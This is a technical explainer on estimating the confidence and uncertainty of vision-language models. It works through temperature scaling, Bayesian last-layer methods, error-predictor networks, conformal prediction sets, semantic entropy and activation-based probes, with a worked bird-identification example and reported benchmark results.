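Suppose a second photo of the sparrow has a similarity of 0.30 to the caption for song sparrow, 0.28 to the one for Lincoln's sparrow and 0.22 to the one for house sparrow. The model divides each similarity by a number called the temperature, $\tau$, to get the logits for softmax.

*Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (Fuchs, Bary and Macq, 2026) gives 0.01 as the typical temperature, equivalent to a scale factor of 100. The logits are then 30, 28 and 22. Only the differences between them matter, so we can subtract 30 from each and take the exponentials of 0, −2 and −8. These are 1, 0.135 and 0.0003, and the first makes up 88% of their total.

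| Captions | Temperature | Song sparrow | Lincoln's sparrow | House sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| All three | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Without Lincoln's sparrow | 0.01 | above 0.99 | not offered | below 0.001 |

The top probability measures how much higher the best caption scores than the others on the list, not how well it fits the photo. Doubling the temperature lowers the top probability from 0.88 to 0.72, although the photo, the model and the ranking stay the same. Removing the caption for Lincoln's sparrow raises the top probability above 0.99. If the bird really is a Lincoln's sparrow, an app that doesn't offer that species will name the wrong one with almost complete confidence.

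The best caption's lead over the others is still more informative than its fit with the image alone. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) compares several confidence measures by error-detection AUROC, which shows how well each one separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. For a CLIP model on ImageNet, the best caption's probability had an AUROC of 80.7, while its raw similarity to the image had only 65.8. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over all the captions, had 78.3.

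The top probability tends to be a worse guide to whether an answer is right when the model is often wrong. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 13 image collections. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of everyday objects and animals, CLIP was right 88.3% of the time and the top probability's AUROC was 89.9. On EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten types of land, CLIP was right 35.8% of the time and the AUROC fell to 64.1. A user who doesn't know how accurate the model is on a new task therefore can't know how far to trust its confidence.

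Longer lists of captions also make errors harder to detect. In a test in the appendix to *ViLU*, CLIP had to pick the right caption for images from the web. The AUROC for detecting its errors from the top probability fell from 92.7 with 128 candidate captions to 83.7 with 32,768.

### Adjusting the temperature

Temperature scaling adjusts the temperature $\tau$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The developer collects photos with known labels and picks the $\tau$ that gives the lowest average penalty. The penalty for each photo is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label, so it is large when the model is confident in a wrong label.

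Suppose ten photos all have the similarities above, and seven show song sparrows while three show Lincoln's sparrows. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is 0.13 for each song sparrow and 2.13 for each Lincoln's sparrow, for an average of 0.73. At 0.02, the losses are 0.33 and 1.33, and the average is 0.63. The second temperature has the lower average loss, and its top probability of 0.72 is close to the 70% of photos that the model gets right.

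A temperature that suits one set of photos may not suit another. In *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) fitted a temperature on ImageNet and used it on seven other datasets. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It fell from 8.7 to 2.7 percentage points on photos of scenes and from 11.5 to 3.6 on frames from videos of human activities. But it rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on photos of food and from 1.5 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10, two datasets on which CLIP was already fairly well calibrated.

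Temperature scaling does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In Lafon and colleagues' tests, it raised the average AUROC only from 81.8 to 82.0. Changing the temperature never reorders the captions for a single photo, so the model gives the same answers. It can change which of two photos has the higher confidence, but only because of how their other captions score. Suppose one photo has one other caption, scoring 0.02 below the best, and a second photo has ten, each scoring 0.05 below the best. At a temperature of 0.01, the photos' top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.94. At 0.02, they are 0.73 and 0.55, so the first photo now has the higher confidence.

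### Treating the model's numbers as uncertain

The methods so far use the model's similarities as they are. But a network trained on slightly different data would have slightly different weights, and might give a different answer for the same photo. This variation is a form of epistemic uncertainty, and several methods try to estimate it.

Dropout sampling is an early and simple method of this kind. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. To estimate uncertainty, a developer leaves dropout on after training and runs the same photo through the network many times. If five runs give song sparrow probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.92 and 0.43, the average is 0.74, and the wide spread suggests that the model is uncertain. The method needs no new labels, but it requires a network with dropout layers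 and a full run for each sample.

The extra runs don't always improve the certainty estimate. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compares dropout sampling with the ordinary top probability for eleven ImageNet classifiers, mostly older or small ones. Dropout sampling did slightly worse on every one, though none of them were models that match images to text. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) add in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* that applying such methods directly to large pretrained models can take a lot of computation.

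BayesVLM, the method that Baumann and colleagues introduced, avoids the repeated runs by calculating the uncertainty directly. It treats only the last layer of CLIP's image network and the last layer of its text network as uncertain. For each of these layers, it replaces the fixed weights with a bell-shaped distribution centred on their trained values. The width depends on how sharply the training error rises when a weight moves away from its trained value. In the simplest case, with a single weight,

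$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{h + \lambda}$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the training error and $\lambda$ is a constant that reflects a general preference for small weights. If $h$ is 99 and $\lambda$ is 1, the variance is 0.01, so the training data have fixed the weight precisely. If $h$ is 3, the variance is 0.25, and a wide range of values would have fitted the data almost as well. Statisticians call this a Laplace approximation.

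Uncertain weights produce uncertain embeddings. Each number in the image embedding now has a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and so does each number in a caption's embedding, with mean $\nu_i$ and variance $\rho_i^2$. The expected similarity is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i \mu_i \nu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\nu_i^2 + \rho_i^2)}}$$

Without the variances, this is ordinary cosine similarity. For an image embedding with means (3, 4) and a caption embedding with means (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If the variances of the image embedding add up to 11, its effective length grows from 5 to 6, and the similarity falls to 24/30 = 0.80.

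The image's uncertainty shrinks its similarity to every caption by the same factor, here five sixths. This brings the similarities closer together and lowers the top probability, much as a higher temperature would. Unlike temperature scaling, which applies the same correction to every photo, BayesVLM applies a larger correction to photos whose embeddings are less certain. It also uses the variance of each similarity to moderate the final probabilities.

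To estimate the curvature, Baumann and colleagues used 327,000 pairs of images and captions from CLIP's training data and no labels for the task. Another collection of image–caption pairs worked nearly as well, which matters because many companies keep their training data private. BayesVLM had the lowest ECE on all seven datasets, between 0.7 and 4.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 to 11.5 for unmodified CLIP. Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also used the uncertainties to choose which images to label for further training, which generally produced more accurate models than choosing images at random.

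The evidence that BayesVLM finds errors is weaker. In Lafon and colleagues' tests, its average AUROC was 84.2, modestly above the 81.8 for the top probability. Lin and colleagues tested a CLIP model of the same size on five datasets, and BayesVLM did worse than the top probability on all of them, including ImageNet, where it scored 79.4 against 80.7. BayesVLM is therefore a good choice for developers who want probabilities that match the share of right answers, but it is not a dependable way to find wrong answers.

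### Comparing the photo with other photos

*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) shows that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in two separate regions. The gap between these regions affects the similarity score, so even a photo and a caption that match well have a fairly low similarity. One solution is to let CLIP choose the answer, then check it by comparing the photo with other photos of the class it chose.

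Lin and colleagues' method, ICPE, works as follows:

1. The developer collects labelled photos of every class and computes their image embeddings.
2. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising correlated numbers, reduces each embedding to 128 numbers.
3. For each class, the method calculates the mean of these numbers and how they vary, which defines a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian.
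4. For a new photo, it calculates how probable the embedding is under each class's Gaussian and applies softmax to the logarithms of these values.
5. It averages the result for CLIP's chosen class with CLIP's top probability.

Suppose CLIP gives song sparrow a probability of 0.88, but the photo looks different from most of the labelled song sparrow photos, so the fourth step gives that class only 0.30. The combined confidence is (0.88 + 0.30)/2 = 0.59, so the uncertainty is 0.41. Lin and colleagues suggest treating an uncertainty above 0.4 as a likely error, so the app would flag this answer.

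The Gaussian shows how much a class varies, which a single average photo would not. For example, song sparrows might vary widely in colour while another species is nearly uniform. A photo two units from the average would be ordinary for a song sparrow but very unusual for the other species.

ICPE raised the AUROC of a CLIP model from 80.7 to 87.5 on ImageNet and from 63.3 to 96.4 on EuroSAT. Results for a CLIP model that cuts images into smaller patches are harder to interpret, because the paper reports the same top-probability scores for it as for SigLIP, a different model, on three datasets. ICPE needed only ten labelled photos per class to beat the other methods on ImageNet. With fewer than about 400 per class, a simpler Gaussian that ignores correlations between the 128 numbers worked better.

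But ICPE depends on the new photos resembling the labelled ones. Lin and colleagues built the Gaussians from ImageNet and tested them on three variants of it. ICPE did better than the top probability on newly collected photos (86.2 against 81.3) and slightly better on artificially corrupted ones (82.5 against 81.5). It did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos that classifiers find especially hard (68.8 against 76.1).

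Applying softmax in the fourth step also discards information about how well the photo fits any class. If the logarithms for a photo are −200 for song sparrow and −210 for Lincoln's sparrow, both classes fit very poorly, yet softmax gives song sparrow more than 0.999. A bird from a species outside the collection could therefore get a high score. Judging from sample images, Lin and colleagues think the method mainly detects ambiguous photos and wrong labels, though it also flagged some unusual objects.

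### Training a second model to predict errors

ViLU, from Lafon and colleagues, leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small additional network to predict whether each of CLIP's answers is wrong. The network learns from examples of CLIP's successes and failures.

The small network takes in three lists of numbers. The first two are the embedding of the photo and the embedding of the caption CLIP chose. The third is a blend of all the captions on offer, which a calculation called cross-attention produces. If $v$ is the photo's embedding, $t_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$ and $d$ is the length of the lists, the weight of each caption and the blend are

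$$\alpha_j = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q v)\cdot(W_K t_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad b = \sum_j \alpha_j\, W_V t_j$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are tables of numbers learned in training. Suppose the weights for the sparrow photo are 0.55 for song sparrow, 0.40 for Lincoln's sparrow and 0.05 for house sparrow. The blend then lies between the first two captions, which gives the network evidence that the chosen species has a close rival. Because the blend has the same length for any number of captions, the method also works when the list changes.

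Four layers of neurons then turn the three lists into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means a likely error. The network learns from photos with known labels to output 1 when CLIP is wrong and 0 when it is right. Errors are usually the minority, so each one gets more weight. In a batch with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, each error has a weight of $\ln(1 + 80/20) = 1.61$.

The table gives the error-detection AUROC for four of the 13 datasets and the average for all of them.

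| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | Top probability | BayesVLM | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 89.9 | 92.6 | 98.3 |
| ImageNet | 62.0% | 80.8 | 81.5 | 89.5 |
| EuroSAT | 35.8% | 64.1 | 74.3 | 98.8 |
| Aircraft models | 18.1% | 75.7 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| Average of 13 | 62.7% | 81.8 | 84.2 | 93.2 |

Lafon and colleagues also measured false alarms. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of CLIP's errors, the top probability also flags 70.6% of the right answers on average, so it is almost useless as an alarm. ViLU reduces the false alarm rate to 29.9%.

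On ImageNet, a version of ViLU that used only the photo's embedding scored 78.7, lower than the top probability did. Adding the chosen caption raised the score to 88.8, and adding the blend of candidate captions raised it only to 89.5. The blend helped much more on web images whose candidate captions changed from batch to batch, raising the score from 88.9 to 95.2. ImageNet's list of candidate captions is fixed, so the network can learn from the training photos which classes CLIP confuses and relies less on the blend.

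The labelled photos give ViLU an advantage over the top probability. On EuroSAT, a similar network that received only the image embedding scored 95.9, probably because it had learned to recognise the types of land that CLIP gets wrong. A developer with enough labelled photos to train such a network could use them to train a more accurate classifier instead. But on ImageNet, ViLU overtook the top probability with only 2.5% of the training data.

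Most of ViLU's advantage disappears when it has no training photos from the task. Lafon and colleagues trained it on 12 million general images and captions, then tested it on 12 datasets without further training. When set to catch 95% of wrong answers, it also flagged 68.6% of right ones, compared with 70.5% for the top probability. They report in the text that ViLU improved on all 12 datasets, but their table shows that it was worse on four: CIFAR-10, food, textures and cars. On cars, it flagged 84.1% of right answers, compared with 73.4% for the top probability. ViLU did not do better on these four even though, according to the appendix, this version also received the top probability as an input.

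Training on images from all 12 datasets together reduced the false alarms to 63.1%, according to the same appendix, still far above ViLU's rate when it trains on a single task. In a separate test on sketches of ImageNet's categories, a ViLU trained on ordinary photos gave 73.1% false alarms, slightly more than the top probability's 70.9%. Further training on five labelled sketches per category lowered this to 54.4%. ViLU therefore seems to learn the typical mistakes of one model on one kind of image, more than general signs that a match is doubtful. It could suit an app with a fixed list of birds and a supply of checked photos, but it would add little for a user who types in a new list of captions.

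ViLU's score doesn't show why a prediction was flagged as a likely error. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts errors from the output of a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that FaCT uses to split embeddings into recurring patterns. Its predictor uses the 300 strongest of 49,152 patterns and also tries to identify the type of failure. When CLIP was wrong, patterns specific to one class tended to weaken, while ambiguous or style-related patterns tended to strengthen. The AUROC was 93.9 on CIFAR-10 and 81.4 on ImageNet. These results aren't comparable with ViLU's because the test images included corrupted images and images altered to fool CLIP.

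### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It requires a calibration set, which consists of labelled photos that the developer didn't use for training. Zeng and colleagues describe the standard procedure:

1. For each calibration photo, calculate a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label. A high score means the right label looked unlikely.
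2. Choose the share of sets that should contain the right label, such as 90%. This share is called the coverage.
3. Sort the scores. With $n$ photos and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, take the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new photo, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration photos and 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. The original fence-post photo has probabilities of 58% for song sparrow, 39% for Lincoln's sparrow and 3% for house sparrow, so its set contains the first two species. The second photo, with 88% and 12%, gets only song sparrow.

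The guarantee follows from counting. Put the new photo together with the 99 calibration photos and sort all 100 by their scores for the right label. If the new photo comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case its score is no higher than the threshold and the right label is in the set. In symbols,

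$$P(\text{right label is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is or whether its probabilities are calibrated. An overconfident model gives many correct labels a low probability, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. The argument does require exchangeability, which means the calibration photos and the new photo could swap places without changing the probabilities of what the developer observes.

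The 90% guarantee is an average over photos and possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration photos, the real coverage for a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The guarantee also doesn't mean that the fence-post bird has a 90% chance of being one of the two species in its prediction set. That photo is blurred, and prediction sets for blurred photos may be wrong more often than others.

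### Results for matching models in 2026

A set can satisfy the guarantee and still be too large to be useful. Fuchs and colleagues applied the standard procedure to a CLIP model with 1,000 calibration images per dataset and 90% coverage. The last column shows how often the set contained the right label for the worst-performing class.

| Dataset | Classes | CLIP's accuracy | Average labels per set | Coverage of worst class |
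|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 37 | 89.1% | 1.06 | 11% |
| Food | 101 | 85.9% | 1.20 | 44% |
| Flowers | 102 | 70.8% | 5.50 | 0% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 24.9% | 18.11 | 0% |

A set with 18 aircraft accurately shows that CLIP can't tell them apart, but it hardly narrows the choice. The pet results are excellent on average, but the last column shows that the set almost always left out the right answer for one breed. In a bird app, 90% coverage overall could likewise mean that the sets nearly always include the right answer for song sparrows but often leave it out for Lincoln's sparrows.

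Adaptive prediction sets can help by using a different score, the sum of the probabilities from the highest down to that of the right label. On pets, this raised the coverage of the worst breed from 11% to 90%, while the average set grew only from 1.06 to 1.63 labels. On flowers and aircraft, coverage of the worst class stayed at about zero. Fuchs and colleagues also gave more weight to calibration images that resembled the new image. This made many of the sets slightly smaller but hardly changed the differences in coverage between classes.

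The sets of candidate labels shrink more when the model ranks the right label higher. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write several versions of each caption, then checked how consistently each label stayed near the top. A label that scores well with only one wording is a weak candidate. For CLIP on ImageNet with 95% coverage, this reduced the average set from 10.1 labels to 5.7. Averaging the scores over the different wordings gave 6.9, so most of the gain came from using several captions. For MobileCLIP2-S4, the most accurate model they tested, the method reduced the average only from 3.1 labels to 3.0.

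Smaller sets of labels are an improvement only if they still contain the right answer as often as promised. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) tested several ways of adjusting CLIP's answers using other images, aiming for sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time. Its own method reduced the average set from 10.77 labels to 8.61 while keeping that rate at 90%. A competing method, TransCLIP, averaged 7.83 labels, but its sets contained the right answer only 86.1% of the time.

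### When the guarantee fails

Exchangeability does not hold under distribution shift. Suppose the calibration photos are sharp telephoto pictures, but the app's users take phone photos at dusk. The right species will more often get a probability below 0.15, and the threshold of 0.85 will exclude it. If this happens with 25% of dusk photos, coverage is 75% instead of the promised 90%.

The loss of coverage can be much larger. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined several prediction tasks on tabular data in a COVID-19 case study. Coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data, and from 12% to 100% on test data. Standard tests detected a shift in every task, but couldn't distinguish the tasks where coverage collapsed from those where it held. Images may behave differently, but the result suggests that good coverage during development is poor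 evidence of good coverage in use.

Prediction sets can reach 90% coverage overall in use but still cover some kinds of image less often. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) mixed 90% ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 10% corrupted ones. Standard sets contained the right label about 90% of the time overall, but less often for images that resembled ones the model had misclassified. The paper's methods improved coverage for these images without making the sets larger on average.

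Giving more weight to calibration photos of the kind that users actually take can repair the guarantee. If dusk photos make up 30% of use but only 1% of the calibration set, each should count 30 times as much as it would without weighting. In a calibration set of 1,000 photos, a few odd ones among the ten dusk photos could then shift the threshold considerably. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) limits the largest weights to keep the threshold stable, then aims for higher coverage to make up for the error this introduces. Weighting cannot help if the calibration set has no dusk photos.

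Models that match images to text add another kind of shift, because users can change the captions. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) audits conformal prediction for CLIP and two similar models under changes in both vocabulary and images. A threshold of 0.85 calibrated with a list of three sparrow species doesn't carry over to a list of thirty. Some of the probability goes to the extra captions, so the right species may fall below 0.15 for the same photo. The developer can fix this by rerunning the calibration photos with the new captions, as long as those photos include the new species.

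## Estimating certainty when a model answers in words

A matching model divides its probability among supplied captions, but an answering model writes its own text, so it has no fixed list of answers. Suppose that, for the fence-post photo, an answering model would write "song sparrow" with probability 30%, "It's a song sparrow" with 25%, "*Melospiza melodia*" (the scientific name) with 15% and "Lincoln's sparrow" with 30%. The first three answers all mean song sparrow and total 70%, though no single wording has more than 30%. A useful confidence score has to combine wordings that mean the same thing, but there are far too many possible wordings to list.

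A model may also base its answer on common word patterns instead of the image. In *HARMONY*, Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes "The man is looking up". The earlier words may make "up" likely whatever the picture shows. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) tested this kind of problem by adding more and more noise to the part of an image that held the key evidence, and found that the models' confidence stayed surprisingly stable.

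Methods that rely on the model's confidence will miss some of the resulting errors, because the model is confident in them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the 20% of each model's answers that depended least on the image. On HallusionBench, a set of deliberately tricky visual questions, most of the models had 25–30% of these answers wrong but above their median confidence. On POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present, the share was 5–15%.

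### Token probability

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but penalises long answers. If "song" has a probability of 0.60 and "sparrow" 0.95, the answer "song sparrow" has a probability of 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. "This looks like a song sparrow" names the same bird, but if its first four words have probabilities of 0.90, 0.50, 0.98 and 0.95, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.24.

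The usual correction for an answer of $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$ is the geometric mean:

$$\tilde{P} = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{L} p_l\right)^{1/L}$$

This gives 0.75 for the short answer and 0.79 for the sentence. The scores are now similar, but four of the six numbers used to calculate the sentence's score concern phrasing, which partly hides the model's uncertainty about "song".

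Token probability needs no extra runs. Its worst failure is saturation, where every answer gets nearly the same high score. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence was at least 0.9 on all 2,000 short answers and averaged 0.999, though only 55.6% of the answers were right. The paper suggests that short answers may be part of the cause, since training a model to follow instructions can push nearly all the probability onto one token. A much smaller model in the same test spread its scores more widely and had about half the calibration error.

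### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any model that produces text and requires a few extra words or one more run. But the number is generated text, so it may reflect how people usually talk about certainty more than the model's chance of being right.

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with average token probability on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about images that also require everyday knowledge. Neither measure would be much help in picking out wrong answers from the five models tested, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters. The AUROC for detecting errors was between 0.58 and 0.70 for stated confidence and between 0.51 and 0.63 for token probability.

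Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, got a very different result for token probability. The study tested two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photos of food, with four dishes to choose from. Ferdous degraded the photos in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, each at three strengths. Including the original photos, this gave 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions across the two models.

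Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The table gives the results for some of them.

| Photos | Wrong answers, of about 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
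| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability scored 0.92 to 0.98 in seven of the nine conditions that Ferdous tabulates, while stated confidence was mostly close to guessing. The row for the original photos is weak evidence because it depends on a single wrong answer. The more informative rows, with 7 to 13 errors, show the same pattern.

In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average token probability by 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its token probability no longer separated right answers from wrong ones either. Temperature scaling fitted on undamaged photos worsened Qwen2-VL's calibration in severe low light. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, since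 a confidence threshold applied afterwards would miss this failure.

In a small pilot, SmolVLM gave a usable confidence number in one of five attempts and otherwise only named a dish. Its token probability usually detected errors better than chance, but less reliably than Qwen2-VL's.

The study covers only 100 images per condition, one dataset and small models, and Ferdous warns that the prompt may have encouraged Qwen2-VL's constant 0.90. The four-way choice may also explain part of the difference from the results on A-OKVQA. When the answer has to be one of four dish names, the probability is split among few wordings, and the token probabilities work much like a classifier's softmax. The AUROC of 0.92 probably won't carry over to an app that asks an open question about a bird.

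### Asking the same question ten times

If a model is uncertain, its answers should vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. A developer sets the model to choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, collects several answers, and groups those that mean the same thing, usually with a separate language model.

Suppose someone asks what time of day the sparrow photo shows. Of ten sampled answers, six mean noon, three mean afternoon and one means morning. If $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is

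$$H = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

The entropy is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and an even split among three meanings would score 1.10. Without grouping by meaning, "noon", "midday" and "around twelve" would count as three different answers. Ten differently worded answers would then score 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, even if most of them agreed.

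This version only counts answers, so it needs only the model's text output. Mushtaq and colleagues call it cluster entropy, and use "semantic entropy" only for a version that weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. Both versions need about ten extra runs of a large model.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In an example from Huy and colleagues, a model shown a photo of a bag that looks like a pouch always answers "pouch", so the entropy of its answers is zero. Sampling reveals uncertainty only if the model gives some probability to another answer, and here the network's interpretation of the image is fixed before it generates any text.

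Huy and colleagues tested this explanation on VILP, a dataset of images that contradict what the question leads one to expect. They took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and measured how sharply the model's internal representation of the image pointed to particular words. Semantic entropy was high when the representation was vague and low when it was sharp, so semantic entropy did not flag the errors where the model had confidently misread the image.

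### Adding noise to the image

Visual Semantic Entropy, the method that Huy and colleagues propose, varies the photo as well as the sampling:

1. The model gives its normal answer, which is the one to be checked.
2. The method makes ten copies of the photo, each with a little random noise.
3. The model answers the same question once for each copy.
4. The method groups the ten answers by meaning and picks the most typical answer in each group.
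5. It measures how far apart these typical answers are, and gives more weight to larger groups.

If $d_{kj}$ is the distance in meaning between the typical answers of groups $k$ and $j$, the uncertainty is

$$u = \sum_{k \ne j} w_k w_j d_{kj}$$

Suppose the model answers "song sparrow" for seven copies of the bird photo and "Lincoln's sparrow" for three, and the distance between the two meanings is 0.5. Counting the pair in both orders gives an uncertainty of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the three answers were "duck" instead, with a distance of 0.9, the uncertainty would be 0.38. Ordinary semantic entropy would be the same in both cases because it ignores how different the meanings are.

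The method keeps the question fixed because rewording it can hide the effect of changing the image. When Huy and colleagues varied both, the answers grouped more by the wording of the question than by the version of the image. Sensitivity to wording is a flaw in the model, but it doesn't show whether the photo is ambiguous.

On A-OKVQA, Visual Semantic Entropy had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.80 for the five models, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 for semantic entropy. Most of the gain comes from the noise. For Qwen2.5-VL, adding noise to ordinary semantic entropy raised its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.76, and the new way of grouping and weighting answers raised it to 0.78. Noise worked better on objects mentioned in the question or answer than elsewhere, which suggests that the method responds to relevant parts of the picture.

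The results on deliberately misleading images are more mixed. On VILP, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Google's Gemma 3. On a second set of misleading images, it rose by about 0.10 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.08 for Gemma 3. Noise can therefore expose some misreadings that repeated sampling misses, but at an AUROC of 0.65, many still go undetected.

### Combining the photo's ambiguity with the spread of answers

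*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) estimates uncertainty once from the input and once from the answers, then combines the results. For the first estimate, a trained addition to CLIP turns the embeddings of the image and the question into probability distributions. A wide distribution means the input is ambiguous. For the second, the method samples 50 answers and calculates the volume their embeddings span, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned lower probability.

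If the input suggests an uncertainty of $m_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and the answers suggest $m_1$ with variance $\sigma_1^2$, the combined estimate is

$$m = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + m_1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_1^2}$$

Suppose the blurred sparrow photo gives a score of 0.8 with a variance of 0.04, while the answers, which nearly all agree, give 0.2 with a variance of 0.01. The weights are 25 and 100, so the combined estimate is (25 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2)/125 = 0.32. The blur raises the score above the 0.2 that the answers alone would give. The final score adds a margin for how uncertain the combined estimate is.

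Zhang and Carlone treat the input's ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of answers as epistemic. The two can overlap, because a blurred photo can also make the answers vary, and the formula may then count some of the blur twice.

With LLaVA-1.5-13B, FUSE achieved AUROCs of 0.88, 0.76 and 0.80 on three sets of questions about images, compared with 0.84, 0.71 and 0.76 for semantic entropy. The best earlier method, UMPIRE, which uses only the answers, scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.77. Without the extra weight on unlikely answers, FUSE scored within 0.002 of UMPIRE, so there is little evidence that the input estimate helps. FUSE was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.04 on each dataset. It needs 50 runs per question and 500 labelled questions for calibration, and these results come from an old model.

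### Reading the model's internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, may contain information about the image that its output probabilities don't show. HARMONY trains a smaller network on labelled examples to predict from these activations and other inputs whether the whole answer is right, much as ViLU learns to predict CLIP's mistakes. For every token, the network receives the text, the probability and the model's activations from a chosen layer.

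Mushtaq and colleagues tested HARMONY with four answering models on A-OKVQA and on VizWiz, a set of photos and questions from blind people. Many VizWiz photos don't show what the person asked about. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models.

| Method | A-OKVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability (geometric mean) | 0.66–0.78 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.81 | 0.64–0.71 |
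| HARMONY | 0.82–0.84 | 0.87–0.89 |

An older method that uses only internal activations scored 0.85 to 0.87 on VizWiz, so most of the advantage there doesn't depend on HARMONY's particular design. For LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, a text-only version of HARMONY scored 0.59. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.80, adding activations instead raised it to 0.81, and adding both raised it to 0.84, so the two signals overlap a good deal. For LLaVA-7B, activations from the middle of the network worked better than those from the last layer, possibly because the last layer is too specialised in choosing the next word.

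A system whose confidence score has an AUROC near 0.9 may still have to decline to answer most questions. With HARMONY, LLaVA-13B could answer only 20% of VizWiz questions if one in ten of its answers was allowed to be wrong, and 41% if one in five was. On the easier A-OKVQA, the figures were 65% and 92%. The VizWiz figures are low partly because the model is often wrong, which no confidence score can change.

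HARMONY runs the answering model only once and adds a small network of 113 million parameters. But it needed about 2,000 labelled examples to match token probability and about 6,000 to beat the best earlier methods. Its AUROC also fell as Mushtaq and colleagues replaced more of the test questions with questions from a different dataset, though it remained higher than that of the alternatives.

### What each method needs

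The choice of method often depends on what the model's owner makes available. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), five models with downloadable weights provided all their logits, and three others provided only the log-probabilities of tokens. The confidence analysis excluded two more models, including Gemini 2.0, because access to them was limited.

| Method | Access | Extra computation per question | Labelled examples |
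|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few words or one run | None |
| Semantic entropy (counting answers) | Text | About 10 runs, plus grouping | None |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | Text | About 10 runs, plus grouping | None |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none | None |
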